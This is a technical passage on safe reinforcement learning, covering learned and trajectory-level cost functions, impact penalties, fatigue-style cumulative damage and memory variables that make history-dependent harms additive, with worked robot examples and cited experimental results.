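*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), a second method from the same researchers, relaxes the division into safe and unsafe runs and accepts unlabelled runs with any degree of harm. It uses the learned cost to predict the total future cost of an action, much as in dynamic programming, and the agent balances this prediction against imitation. On the circling task, safety got gradually worse as the number of unsafe runs in the training data was cut from 50 to 20, 10 and 5. The method still stayed ahead of its rivals at every level, which supports the claim that a per-step cost needs only modest data.

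A fitted cost can rank every run correctly and still make an unsafe policy appear to meet its limit on expected cost. Suppose three equally likely runs have true costs of 0, 10 and 100, and the limit is 20. Learned costs of 0, 10 and 30 give the same order and put the same run over the limit, but they average about 13 instead of 37, so the policy appears to meet the limit. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that this is a common problem. A robot that collides once often ends up among obstacles where it is likely to collide again, so a few runs have very large costs. The standard Bradley–Terry fit tends to spread costs symmetrically instead.

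One method shifts the learned costs so that the limit is 0 and trains the model to score unsafe runs above a margin instead of just above 0. It adjusts the margin during training so that the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share that people label unsafe. With the standard fit, the agents' average cost exceeded the true limit in five of six simulated robot tasks. With the margin, it stayed within the limit in all six. The largest difference was in a button-pressing task with a limit of 40, where the average cost fell from 50.8 to 37.5 and the reward fell only from 9.0 to 8.7. A margin that is too large makes the agent overcautious.

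Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, do without a cost function. They train the policy directly on short segments of runs, each labelled safe or unsafe, but additivity comes back in the score they give a segment $\sigma$:

$$\psi(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy and $\beta$ is a fixed weight. An action adds to the score if the new policy is more likely to take it than the reference policy is. Training raises the scores of safe segments and lowers those of unsafe ones. Because the score is a sum over steps, training makes each action more or less likely in its state regardless of what happened earlier in the segment.

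The average cost stayed within the limit in 14 of the 17 simulated tasks for which Gong and colleagues list results. They also had people label simulated driving and then judge the trained agents. The people judged 85 per cent of runs safe, compared with 63 per cent for a method that first learns separate reward and cost models. The test was small, with ten runs per method for each of three random seeds, but it is the only one of these control experiments in which people supplied the safety labels. In the simulated benchmarks, the true cost is a sum of per-step costs. Good results there show that labels on whole runs or segments can recover such a sum, but they are not evidence about hazards for which none exists.

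Splitting a run into segments can also hide such hazards from the labeller. Gong and colleagues scale the safety threshold of their simulated labels to segment length, so a segment one-tenth as long as the run gets one-tenth of the limit. This is sound when the total harm is a sum over steps, because a run whose segments all stay within their shares also stays within the limit. But a delivery robot does no damage with only one hot pass, so a person who sees one pass at a time would label both halves of a hot-hot run safe.

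Labelling whole runs corrects the labels, but a constraint on the learned cost may still allow unsafe runs. Suppose each hot pass has a learned cost of 0.25 and each cool pass −0.75, and a run is classified as unsafe if its total is above 0. Hot-hot has a total of 0.5, runs with one hot pass have −0.5 and cool-cool has −1.5, so all four runs are classified correctly. But if the constraint requires the *expected* total to be at most 0, as Li and colleagues do with their learned cost, a robot that always chooses the hot aisle satisfies it. The robot produces hot-hot and cool-hot runs equally often, so its average total is exactly 0, yet half its runs end in damage. A margin makes this less likely by raising the total for hot-hot, but a low enough total for the harmless runs can still offset it.

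### Sums that overstate the harm

A sum does not have to equal the harm to be useful for safety. If it is never smaller than the harm, keeping the sum low keeps the harm low too. The best-known example is the *union bound*: if the probability of an accident at step $t$ is $p_t$, then

$$P(\text{at least one accident}) \le \sum_t p_t .$$

If each of 1,000 independent steps has a 0.001 risk of an accident, the risks sum to 1.0, but the probability of at least one accident is $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$. The sum is larger because it counts a run with two accidents twice. The difference is very small at the low risks designers usually aim for. With a risk of 0.00001 per step, the sum is 0.01 and the probability is 0.00995.

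The bound holds whether or not the steps are independent, but it can be very loose when they are not. Suppose a machine starts one run in a hundred with a fault that causes an accident at every one of 1,000 steps. The risk at each step is 0.01, so the sum is 10, but only 1 per cent of runs have an accident. A designer who required a sum below 0.05 would reject this machine, even though it meets a 5 per cent limit on runs with an accident.

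A large enough per-step penalty can also cover a harm that requires repetition. In the two-aisle task, a penalty of 5 per hot pass gives totals of 10 for hot-hot, 5 for a single hot pass and 0 for cool-cool, which are never below the true damage. The robot then always chooses the cool aisle and earns 1. If it could remember its last aisle, it would alternate and earn 3 or 1 with equal probability, also without damage. Its average reward would be 2, twice what it earns under the per-step penalty.

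Overstating the harm is safer when the designer limits the expected total penalty than when the designer subtracts the penalty from reward. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a hot pass at step 1 and nothing at step 2. The total is still never below the damage, but chance decides step 1, so subtracting the penalty doesn't affect the robot's choice. The robot takes the hot aisle for its higher reward, and half its runs end in damage. If the designer instead set a limit of 1 on the expected total, that total would be 5 whatever the robot did. No policy would meet the limit, so the designer would at least learn that something was wrong.

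### Fitting one charge to the two aisles

A designer who wants to avoid overcharging might fit the charge to observed damage. Let every hot pass cost $p$ and every cool pass 0, and choose $p$ by *least squares*, which minimises the average squared difference between predicted and actual damage. If $w_2$ is the share of hot-hot runs in the data and $w_1$ the share of runs with exactly one hot pass, the designer minimises

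$$w_2(2p-10)^2 + w_1\,p^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p=\frac{20\,w_2}{4\,w_2+w_1}.$$

At step 2 the robot compares $3-p$ for the hot aisle with 1 for the cool aisle, so it chooses the hot aisle whenever $p$ is below 2. The next table shows the result for two datasets. The true value is the expected reward at step 2 minus the expected damage.

| Hot-hot runs | Runs with one hot pass | Cool-cool runs | Fitted charge $p$ | Robot's choice | True value |
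|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 25% | 3.33 | always cool | 1 |
| 5% | 60% | 35% | 1.25 | always hot | 3 − 5 = −2 |

The building, the robot and the damage are the same in both rows, and only the mix of runs in the data differs. Each harmless single pass lowers the charge. Once single-pass runs are more than six times as common as hot-hot runs, the charge drops below 2 and the robot always chooses the hot aisle. Collecting more runs in the same proportions would not help, because the calculation uses the exact proportions and so has no sampling error.

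A more flexible fit would still depend on the mix of runs in the dataset. If the designer also fits a fixed amount per run, the penalty for a hot pass is 5 with the first dataset and about 2.1 with the second. A penalty of 2.1 is just enough to keep the robot in the cool aisle, but with a slightly smaller share of hot-hot runs, the fitted penalty would be too small.

The mix of runs will probably also change once the robot starts using the penalty. Suppose the designer refits the charge after each batch of runs, using only the latest batch. A robot that always chooses hot produces equal numbers of hot-hot and cool-hot runs, which gives a charge of 4, so it switches to cool. The next batch contains no damage, so the charge falls to 0 and the robot switches back. Keeping the old data only slows this cycle. After one batch of hot choices and six equally large batches of cool ones, the charge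 has fallen to 1.82 and the robot returns to the hot aisle.

Sorting the fit's errors by what happened earlier in the run exposes the problem. With the first dataset, the fit predicts damage of 6.67 for a hot-hot run, which is 3.33 too low, and 3.33 for a run with one hot pass, which is 3.33 too high. Random noise in the labels would average out within each group, so an error that keeps the same sign for the same history suggests that the penalty is missing something about the past.

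### Rare disasters and repeated charges

An expected-cost limit constrains only the average, so it doesn't distinguish a policy that scuffs a wall in every run (cost 10) from one that breaks someone's arm in one run in ten (cost 100) and does no harm in the rest. The limit still gives some protection, because when costs are never negative, the probability of a cost of 100 or more is at most the expected cost divided by 100 (Markov's inequality). But to guarantee a probability of at most one in a thousand with this bound, a designer would have to set the limit at 0.1, which also rules out the policy that only scuffs walls.

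The difference shows in the worst runs. The average cost over the worst fifth of runs, called the *conditional value at risk* at 20 per cent, is 10 for the policy with constant costs and 50 for the other. Burnwal and colleagues report this measure for SafeMIL. In one task, their agent had to press a series of buttons while avoiding hazards. Its average cost over all runs was 10 below that of the agent trained on true costs, but its average over the worst fifth was 97 above that same average.

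Another common mistake is to penalize the same harm many times. If a designer sets a penalty of 1 for every step that a vase remains broken, breaking it at step 10 of a 100-step run adds about 90 and breaking it at step 90 adds about 10, although the owner loses one vase either way. If the fastest route to the goal leads through the vase, the robot can reduce its penalty by breaking it later, or by ending the run soon afterwards. Halving the length of a time step would double the penalty for the same behaviour, so a designer can easily check whether a penalty counts events or time by replaying a run with shorter steps.

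Some harms grow with time, so it can be right to penalize every step they last. A robot that blocks a fire exit for ten minutes creates roughly ten times the danger of one that blocks it for a minute. For the vase, the designer should apply the penalty once, at the step when it breaks. The penalty function doesn't need a memory of earlier steps to do this, because the state before the action already includes whether the vase was whole.

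### Penalties on change

Charging for the change from whole to broken works for a vase the designer has thought of. An *impact penalty* tries to cover the harms that nobody has listed by penalising change in general. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the common form as

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda\, d\big(s_t,\, b(s_0,s_{t-1},t)\big).$$

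$R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer specified, $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight, and $d$ measures how far the present state is from a *baseline* state $b$. One choice of $d$, relative reachability, measures how many states the agent could reach from the baseline but can't reach from the present state. Another, attainable utility preservation, measures how much the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals has changed.

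The baseline is usually the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, either since the start of the run or only since the previous step. Measuring from the start can give the agent an incentive to undo useful work. In one example, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so after collecting its reward, the robot can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Measuring only from the previous step removes this incentive because the rescue is already part of the baseline.

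Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step misses delayed harm. Suppose a robot opens the door and leaves the house without closing it, and the wind later knocks over a vase inside. When the robot opens the door, the vase is intact whether or not the robot acts. When the vase falls, it would have fallen even if the robot had done nothing at that step. Neither comparison shows a difference in the vase, so the robot is never penalized for breaking it.

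Designers can correct for this by predicting what would happen later from each of the two states, which penalizes the robot for the vase as soon as it opens the door. But Lindner and colleagues point out that the penalty is then the same whether or not the robot closes the door behind it, so the robot has no reason to close the door and save the vase. They conclude that the field still needs a baseline that encourages robots to close doors without encouraging them to put vases back on conveyor belts. They also note that doing nothing is a poor standard of safety for some tasks, such as driving on a motorway.

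A sum of per-step penalties can still capture a delayed harm. If the state records the door and the vase, the designer can penalize the vase breaking when it happens, and dynamic programming will propagate that penalty back to the open door. The robot then closes the door if doing so loses less reward than the expected penalty for the broken vase. The impact penalty fails here only because it measures change since the last step, which is a poor substitute for harm.

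### Adding up metal fatigue

Mechanical engineers have long used a per-step penalty for a hazard that depends on history. Metal parts can crack after many loads that would each be harmless alone. The *Palmgren–Miner rule*, named after Arvid Palmgren and Milton Miner, estimates the damage as

$$D = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N_i},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of load cycles at level $i$ and $N_i$ is the number of cycles at that level alone that would break the part. Each cycle uses up a fraction $1/N_i$ of the part's life, and the rule predicts failure when $D$ reaches 1. If a bracket can survive 10,000 heavy cycles or 1,000,000 light ones, then 5,000 heavy cycles and 500,000 light ones give $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$.

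The total is the same whether the heavy or the light cycles come first, but the order may change how long the bracket lasts. In smooth specimens, heavy loads at the start can open small cracks that light loads then extend, so the part may fail before $D$ reaches 1. If the light loads come first, the part may last beyond that point. In a part that already has a crack, a single heavy load can instead lengthen the part's life, because it may leave the metal around the crack's tip compressed and slow the crack's growth. No single correction factor would be right for every order of loads.

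Engineers still use the rule because the data it needs are practical to collect. They can measure $N_i$ by testing specimens at one constant load at a time, then apply the results to any mixture of loads. Testing every order would be impossible, because even two load levels and 20 blocks of cycles give more than a million sequences. A designer can allow for the error by retiring parts at a value of $D$ well below 1, though some of those parts would have lasted longer. Where the extra life justifies the effort, inspectors can measure the crack and use its current length to estimate the damage from the next cycle.

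## Learning a penalty from labelled trajectories

An engineer who uses the Palmgren–Miner rule knows that past loads cause the damage and can count them. Designers often know less than this. They may have recordings of good and bad runs but no rule that separates the two and no list of the past events that matter. They can then learn a trajectory-level penalty from the recordings:

1. Collect runs, including some that went wrong.
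2. Label each run safe or unsafe.
3. Train a *safety model*, a classifier that reads a run from start to finish and predicts its label.
4. Use the model's prediction for each new run as the agent's penalty.

A per-step cost can also be fitted to labels on whole trajectories, but only by assuming that each label reflects a sum of costs over the steps. A safety model avoids this assumption by carrying information forward from earlier steps.

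### What a label on a whole run conveys

People can often recognise a bad run without being able to assign a penalty to each action in it. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, give the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole. The same swerve may be fine at low speed but unacceptable on a clear road at high speed. It would be hard to write a penalty for time spent off the lane that covers every case, but someone watching the recording can accept or reject the run. Low and Kumar add that recognising an unsafe pattern is easier than demonstrating what an expert would have done, especially when the machine is hard to control.

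The drawback is that a yes-or-no label gives at most one bit of information about a trajectory of perhaps a thousand steps. Working out which steps caused the harm is called the *credit assignment* problem.

A label on a whole run may also reflect the labeller's memory as much as the hazard. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) mentions the peak–end rule, a tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its ending. Someone with this bias might reject a drive that ended with one hard stop and accept one with many small faults early on. A model with memory can learn this bias along with the hazard.

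Low and Kumar call a run safe only if every unbroken segment of it is safe, so a safe label is more informative than an unsafe one. If a run has 100 steps, a safe label means that all 5,050 of its segments are safe, while an unsafe label means only that at least one is unsafe.

Every segment of a safe run is safe, and every run that contains an unsafe segment is unsafe, so a designer can copy labels in these two cases. A segment of an unsafe run needs its own label because it may be safe by itself. If a designer copied the label of a hot-hot run to each half, the model would learn that a single hot pass is dangerous.

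The definition does not fit every hazard. One rule, for example, allows a car to drive fast through puddles for at most 25 per cent of its route. A car that does so on one of its first two moves is at 50 per cent, but it may finish well below 25. The whole run is then safe even though its beginning, taken alone, is not. A fixed time window avoids the problem. In one of their tasks, Low and Kumar allow a robot to spend at most 15 per cent of the last 20 steps outside a zone. The fourth step outside within any 20 steps breaks the rule, whatever the robot does later.

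### A safety model with memory

Low and Kumar's safety model is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and passes a summary $h$ of the steps so far to the next step. The summary is a list of numbers, and training determines what they represent.

1. Before the first step, every number in $h_0$ is zero.
2. At step $t$, the network takes the state $s_t$, the summary $h_t$ and the action $a_t$, and outputs $\log p_t$, the logarithm of the probability that this step is safe.
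3. It combines the same three inputs into a new summary $h_{t+1}$ for the next step.
4. At the end of the run, the outputs add up to the log-probability that the whole run is safe:

$$\log P(\tau \text{ is safe}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \log p(s_t, h_t, a_t).$$

Suppose the delivery robot now makes three passes, and a second hot pass causes damage whenever it comes. A trained model might give these probabilities:

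| Run | $p$ at step 1 | $p$ at step 2 | $p$ at step 3 | Sum of logarithms | $P$(safe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot, cool, hot | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.05 | −0.01 − 0.01 − 3.00 = −3.02 | 0.05 |
| cool, cool, hot | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.01 − 0.01 − 0.01 = −0.03 | 0.97 |

The third step has the same state and action in both runs. The outputs differ because $h$ contains information about the first hot pass in only one run. If the designer uses $-\log p_t$ as the penalty, the last pass receives a penalty of 3.00 in the first run and 0.01 in the second.

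This penalty is a sum over steps, but only because each term depends on $h$. In the original two-pass task, a model without $h$ would have to satisfy the exchange test in the form

$$P(\text{hot-hot}) \times P(\text{cool-cool}) = P(\text{hot-cool}) \times P(\text{cool-hot}).$$

If the model gave each of the three harmless runs a probability of at least 0.95 of being safe, it would have to give hot-hot at least $0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.90$. It could classify all four runs correctly with a cut-off of 0.5, for example by giving cool-cool 1, each run with one hot pass 0.6, and hot-hot 0.36. But each harmless run with one hot pass would then have a predicted 40 per cent chance of being unsafe.

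The penalty depends on how confident the model is that harm occurred, not on how severe the harm is. A run that scuffs a parcel can get the same penalty as a run that crushes one if the model is certain that both caused damage. To distinguish them, a designer could train one model to detect any damage and another to detect severe damage, and give each its own limit.

Small errors also accumulate over long runs. If a model gives each step of a safe run a 0.999 probability of being safe, the product of these probabilities is 0.95 over 50 steps but only 0.37 over 1,000. A model that works well on short segments may rate long runs as unsafe just because they are long. The designer should test it on runs as long as those the agent will produce.

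### Assigning blame to steps

A short calculation shows how training divides the blame for an unsafe run. The usual loss for this kind of model, binary cross-entropy, is $-\log P$ for a run with a safe label and $-\log(1-P)$ for one with an unsafe label, where $P$ is the predicted probability that the run is safe. The derivative of the loss with respect to each step's output $\log p_t$ is

$$-1 \;\text{ for a safe run}, \qquad \frac{P}{1-P} \;\text{ for an unsafe run}.$$

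Neither expression depends on $t$, so a label pushes all the outputs in its run equally, up if the label is safe and down if it is unsafe. One labelled run alone therefore can't show whether some steps are more to blame than others.

The differences arise because only some steps of an unsafe run also appear in safe runs. The first hot pass of a hot-hot run also occurs in hot-cool runs, with the same state and the same empty summary, and the safe labels on those runs push its output back up. A hot pass that follows another hot pass occurs only in unsafe runs, so its output stays low. The downward push also weakens as the model learns, from 9 when $P$ is 0.9 to about 0.05 when $P$ is 0.05. Once a low output at one step accounts for the label, the outputs at the other steps therefore hardly change.

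A model can predict the labels of whole runs well and still misjudge which steps were responsible. Early and colleagues found an example when they compared models with and without memory on five simulated tasks. They labelled each run with a numerical score computed by a program, rather than a yes or no. In one task, an agent earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key elsewhere, and the state records only the agent's position. The next table gives the average squared error for this task on runs that the models had not seen.

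| Model | Error in a run's score | Error in a step's reward |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, adds up predictions for each step | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| Memory, predicts the score from the final summary | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| Memory, adds up predictions for each step | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| The same, with state and action also fed directly to the output | 0.39 | 0.001 |

Memory reduced the error in the scores by a factor of at least 15. But the model with the most accurate scores was almost as inaccurate about individual steps as the model without memory. It predicts only a final score, so Early and colleagues calculated each step's reward afterwards by subtracting successive predictions, and these differences were never checked during training. The models that add up step rewards during training were far more accurate about steps. Low and Kumar's safety model has the same structure as the one in the last row,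 with a log-probability in place of a reward.

Early and colleagues also swapped some of the scores between runs to imitate careless labelling. On nearly every measure, the best model with memory outperformed the memoryless model trained on perfect labels until at least 30 per cent of its own labels were wrong. This is strong evidence that memory helps on tasks that require it, as all five did by design. Learning what to remember was probably easier than in practice, because the researchers knew that two numbers were enough to summarise the past and gave the models exactly that many.

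Later experiments do not isolate the effect of memory as cleanly. Low and Kumar removed $h$ from the agent but kept it in the safety model, so their test measures how much memory helps the agent rather than the classifier.

### Labels from scripts and labels from people

For each task, Low and Kumar collected about 400,000 runs from an agent that was learning only to maximise reward. A script then labelled each run using a rule that the safety model was not given. For a simulated walking robot, the average speed over the last 50 steps had to stay below a limit. For an air-conditioning system, the server room could not be too hot for two steps in a row. The script also labelled segments of these runs, which added short examples to the data. The trained models classified about 97 to 99 per cent of runs correctly.

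These results show that a recurrent network can learn such rules from plentiful, consistent labels. It would be impractical for a person to supply as many, because labelling 400,000 runs at ten seconds each would take over 1,100 hours, or about 28 working weeks, for a single task. A person also could not judge by eye whether an average speed over 50 steps was just above or just below a limit, so labels near the limit would be unreliable.

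One or two thousand labels is a more realistic number, and the designer can learn more from each run by asking when it went wrong. If harm is irreversible, the labeller only has to name the first checkpoint by which the run had become unsafe. With 50 checkpoints there are 51 possible answers, including "never", so each label can provide up to 5.7 bits of information instead of one.

Graded labels also carry more information, but the labeller has to put numbers on harm again. A few ordered categories, such as "no harm", "minor" and "serious", are easier to use consistently than numbers and still distinguish a scuff from a crush.

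### Fewer labels with TraCeS

TraCeS is a later method designed to need fewer labels. Its model estimates the probability that a run has not yet broken the rule, assuming that a violation cannot be undone. The factor for step $t$ is

$$q_t = \frac{P(\text{no violation by step } t)}{P(\text{no violation by step } t-1)},$$

and the penalty is $-\log q_t$. Suppose the estimated probability is 0.98 after the first step and then falls to 0.96, 0.12 and 0.11. The penalties are 0.02, 0.02, 2.08 and 0.09. The third step has by far the largest, and the fourth has almost none although the run is already very likely unsafe.

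Like the earlier safety model, TraCeS carries a summary of the past from step to step. It also outputs an uncertainty estimate for each penalty. After each batch of runs, Low and colleagues label the runs whose total penalties are most uncertain relative to their average, then retrain the model and continue training the agent.

TraCeS was tested on 12 simulated robot tasks. Some steps, such as those above a speed limit, have a cost of 1, and a run is unsafe if its total cost exceeds 25. The agent sees neither the costs nor the limit of 25. Agents trained with TraCeS had an average cost below 25 in all 12 tasks. Agents trained with a simpler model did so in only five. That model has no memory, and learns a cost for each state and action along with a limit on their sum. With 1,000 labelled runs per task, TraCeS still kept the average below 25 in all 12 tasks, compared with two for the simpler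 model. However, its agents lost some reward. For the walking robot, reward fell from 2,211 to 1,657.

This comparison is not good evidence that memory is necessary, because the simpler model can represent the true rule, which is a limit on a sum of per-step costs. Low and colleagues suggest instead that the simpler model does poorly because its labels do not determine its limit. If training raises the limit and every run's total cost by the same amount, the predictions stay the same.

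The label counts also understate the work involved. In the longer tasks, a "labelled run" has a label every 20 steps, so a run of 1,000 steps has 50 labels. The counts leave out the labelled runs used to train a model in advance, which the main results rely on, although the average cost still stayed below 25 in four tasks where the researchers skipped this stage. The next table gives the average cost for two of the robots when labels are further apart.

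| Labels | Four-legged robot (Ant) | Two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs, every 20 steps | 16.3 | 21.3 |
| 1,000 runs, every 100 steps | 14.0 | 22.6 |
| 5,000 runs, only at the end | 16.6 | 50.8 |

For the runner, five times as many runs did not make up for losing the checkpoints, and results varied widely between repetitions when runs were labelled only at the end. The four-legged robot stayed well within the limit throughout. Low and colleagues suggest that its violations may be easier to identify, or that it can earn a high reward without coming close to the limit.

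The TraCeS paper describes its method as robust to moderate labelling errors, but its robustness depends on the task. When 5 per cent of the labels were wrong, the average cost for a hopping robot rose from 18.0 to 33.9, well over the limit. For the four-legged robot, it stayed below 25 even when 20 per cent were wrong.

In a test with human labels, a person watched the two-legged runner and recorded whether it fell within 150 steps. After training with 100 labelled runs in each of three repetitions, the robot stayed upright in 67 per cent of test runs, compared with 50 per cent for a rival method, RLSF, and 33 per cent for the simpler model. Each figure comes from only 30 test runs. A fall is visible in the robot's posture at a single step, so the test shows that the model can learn from human labels, but not that it can learn a hazard that depends on earlier steps from them.

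TraCeS tends to put the largest penalty near the step where the total cost passes 25, although each earlier costly step contributed just as much. This placement accurately records when the run became unsafe. A planner that knows the running total can trace the penalty back to the earlier steps, but an agent trained by trial and error may need many runs to learn that connection.

### Limits written in text

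*From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) penalises the earlier steps as well. Its Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator (TTCT) also lets the designer state the limit in words, so that one model can handle many rules. One rule begins "You have 10 HP" (hit points, a game character's remaining health). Each touch of lava removes 3 HP, and the agent must not die. The first three touches leave 1 HP and the fourth is fatal, so the danger of a touch depends on how many came before.

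To create training data, Dong and colleagues let an agent act at random, then used a program to match its trajectories with rules they had broken. The more than 200 rules were written from templates and cover counts ("Do not cross lava more than five times"), sequences (no lava after water), distances and hit points. One network converts the rule's text into a vector, and another produces a vector for the trajectory after every step. Training makes the text and trajectory vectors similar when the trajectory has broken the rule and dissimilar when it has not. It also keeps the vectors from steps before the violation dissimilar to the text vector, so the model learns when the rule was broken.

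A second component gives each step before the violation a cost between 0 and 1. For a rule against stepping on grass after lava, lava steps get a fairly high cost, even though they are harmless by themselves. For a rule with hit points, lava gets a higher cost than grass because it does more damage, and both costs rise as the agent gets closer to death.

The evidence that these costs are correct is weaker than the evidence that they help. The labels don't specify the cost of each early step. One part of the component predicts a total from the text, another assigns a cost to each step, and training only makes the step costs add up to the predicted total. Costs near zero at every step would satisfy this equally well. Dong and colleagues show sensible costs for three example runs, but have no true values to compare them with.

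Tests of the full method used three training algorithms, both on a grid of lava, water and grass and on a robot navigation task. Each figure below is the share of runs that broke the rule. The true cost is 1 at the step that breaks the rule and 0 before it.

| Task and algorithm | True cost | TTCT without early costs | Full TTCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 61% | 56% | 28% |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 40% | 52% | 28% |
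| Grid, FOCOPS | 58% | 43% | 48% |
| Navigation, PPO-Lagrangian | 26% | 35% | 19% |
| Navigation, CPPO-PID | 35% | 29% | 11% |
| Navigation, FOCOPS | 41% | 23% | 10% |

The full method was safer than training on the true cost in every row, with similar or higher rewards. Most of the improvement came from the early costs, since without them TTCT did better than the true cost in some rows and worse in others. An exact penalty that arrives only once the harm is done can therefore be a poor training signal, and a less accurate penalty that arrives earlier can lead to safer behaviour. But at least one run in ten still broke the rule, which would be far too many if the hazard were real.

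TTCT does not remove the need for expert programming either, because someone had to write the program that recognised each kind of violation in the training runs. The benefit is that the trained model can then be used in a new setting. An agent trained with it on a second grid, where the lava was arranged differently, broke the rules about as rarely as one trained there on the true cost. The training texts came from templates, so the experiments do not show how well the model would understand rules that people phrase in their own words.

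### When unsafe runs are rare

When most runs are safe, a poor safety model can still have high accuracy. TTCT was tested on whether it could match runs with the rules they had broken, and its accuracy was 98 per cent. It caught 98 per cent of the violations, but only 81 per cent of the violations it reported were real. These figures imply that roughly 8 per cent of the run-rule pairs were violations, so a program that always answered "no violation" would have been about 92 per cent accurate.

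As the agent gets safer, false alarms make up a larger share of the model's alarms. Suppose the model flags 98 per cent of unsafe runs and 2 per cent of safe ones. When half the runs are unsafe, 98 per cent of its alarms are correct, but when one run in a hundred is unsafe, only 33 per cent are. Its accuracy is 98 per cent in both cases, so a designer should measure missed violations and false alarms separately, on runs like those the finished agent will produce.

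Penalties for rare harm are also hard to learn. If one run in a thousand is unsafe, there is a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 runs chosen at random contain no unsafe run. Low and Kumar avoided this problem by collecting runs from an agent that ignored safety. That is acceptable in a simulator, but on a real machine the agent would cause real harm while the runs were being collected.

Labelling the runs the model is most uncertain about can help. When Low and colleagues labelled 1,000 runs at random instead, the average cost exceeded the limit in two of their 12 tasks. For the hopping robot, it was 31.1, compared with 18.0 when they labelled the most uncertain runs. But this method can miss runs that the model is confidently wrong about, so a designer should label some runs at random as well. Low and colleagues also keep old labelled runs and mix them with new ones at each retraining, because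 a model retrained only on a mostly safe agent's latest runs could lose its ability to recognise unsafe ones.

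## Adding memory to the state

A recurrent safety model works because it carries forward information about earlier steps. A designer who knows which earlier events matter can record them directly in the state. An ordinary per-step penalty is then enough, even for a hazard that fails the exchange test.

### Why memory restores additivity

Let $m$ be a memory variable that starts every run at a fixed value $m_0$. After each step, a fixed rule $f$ updates it:

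$$m_{t+1} = f(m_t, s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Suppose the final value determines the harm, so that $F(\tau) = g(m_{T+1})$ for some function $g$. The designer can then charge each step for the change in $g$ that it causes:

$$c(s,m,a,s') = g\big(f(m,s,a,s')\big) - g(m).$$

When we add up these costs over a run, everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t,m_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = g(m_{T+1}) - g(m_0) = F(\tau) - g(m_0).$$

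The last term is the same for every run and is 0 if there is no harm before the agent acts. The harm of the whole run is therefore a sum of per-step costs on the expanded state $(s,m)$.

The expanded state also has the Markov property. The next state depends only on $s$ and $a$, and the rule $f$ then fixes the next memory value:

$$P(s',m' \mid s,m,a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } m' = f(m,s,a,s'),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

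Dynamic programming and the usual CMDP algorithms therefore work as before, except that they store a value for each pair $(s,m)$ instead of each state.

A designer can use the exchange test to check whether a proposed memory is sufficient. Two runs now meet only if they have the same state and the same memory value. Suppose a robot makes four passes, the third hot pass causes damage of 10, and the memory is a flag for whether any pass so far was hot. After two passes, the histories hot-hot and hot-cool have the same flag. If the first continues with hot-cool and the second with cool-cool, the combined damage is 10. Swapping these endings gives 0, so the flag is not sufficient. A counter of hot passes has different values for the two histories, and with this counter, swapping the endings of runs that meet never changes their combined damage.

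### One bit for the two aisles

One bit of memory is enough for the original two-pass task. Let $m = 1$ if chance sent the robot through the hot aisle at step 1, and $m = 0$ otherwise. The penalty is 10 for a hot pass when $m = 1$, and 0 in all other cases.

| Memory at the junction | Value of hot aisle | Value of cool aisle | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m=0$ (cool aisle first) | 3 | 1 | hot |
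| $m=1$ (hot aisle first) | 3 − 10 = −7 | 1 | cool |

Both memory values are equally likely, so the robot earns $(3+1)/2 = 2$ on average and never causes damage.

The robot's policy has to depend on the bit too. Suppose a supervisor counts hot passes and applies exactly the right penalty, but the robot can't read the count. A hot pass at step 2 is then worth $3 - 5 = -2$ on average, so the robot does best by always taking the cool aisle, which earns 1. As a result, it gets only half of the reward it could earn safely.

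### Matching the memory to the hazard

| Harm | Memory variable | Update after each step | When the penalty applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a zone at all | flag | set to 1 on entry | when the flag changes to 1 |
| Total dose above 10 | running total | add the dose | when the total first passes 10 |
| Server room too hot for two steps in a row | counter | add 1 if too hot, otherwise reset to 0 | when the counter reaches 2 |
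| Touching lava after water | finite automaton: "no water yet", "water touched", "rule broken" | change on water, then on lava | on reaching "rule broken" |
| More than 3 of the last 20 steps outside a zone | yes-or-no record of the last 20 steps | add the newest entry, drop the oldest | when the record shows a fourth step outside |
| Driving fast through puddles for over 25% of a route | balance | add 3 for a fast puddle move, subtract 1 for any other move | at the end, if the balance is above 0 |
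| Never flushing a valve during a shift | flag | set to 1 when the agent flushes the valve | at the end, if the flag is still 0 |

A *finite automaton*, in the fourth row, is a machine with a finite set of states and a rule for moving between them when particular events occur. A flag is a simple automaton, as is a counter with a maximum value.

A count of steps outside the zone can't replace the record of recent steps. Two robots may each have spent three of the last 20 steps outside, but if one of those steps is about to drop out of the window for only the first robot, then only that robot can safely go outside again.

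The counter in the third row penalises each overheated spell separately. If a second spell adds no harm, the designer also needs a flag that records whether the first one has happened.

A penalty for an unfinished duty requires a definite end to the run. An agent that can postpone the end indefinitely can also postpone the penalty, so the designer has to set a deadline and include the remaining time in the state.

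### A safety budget in the state

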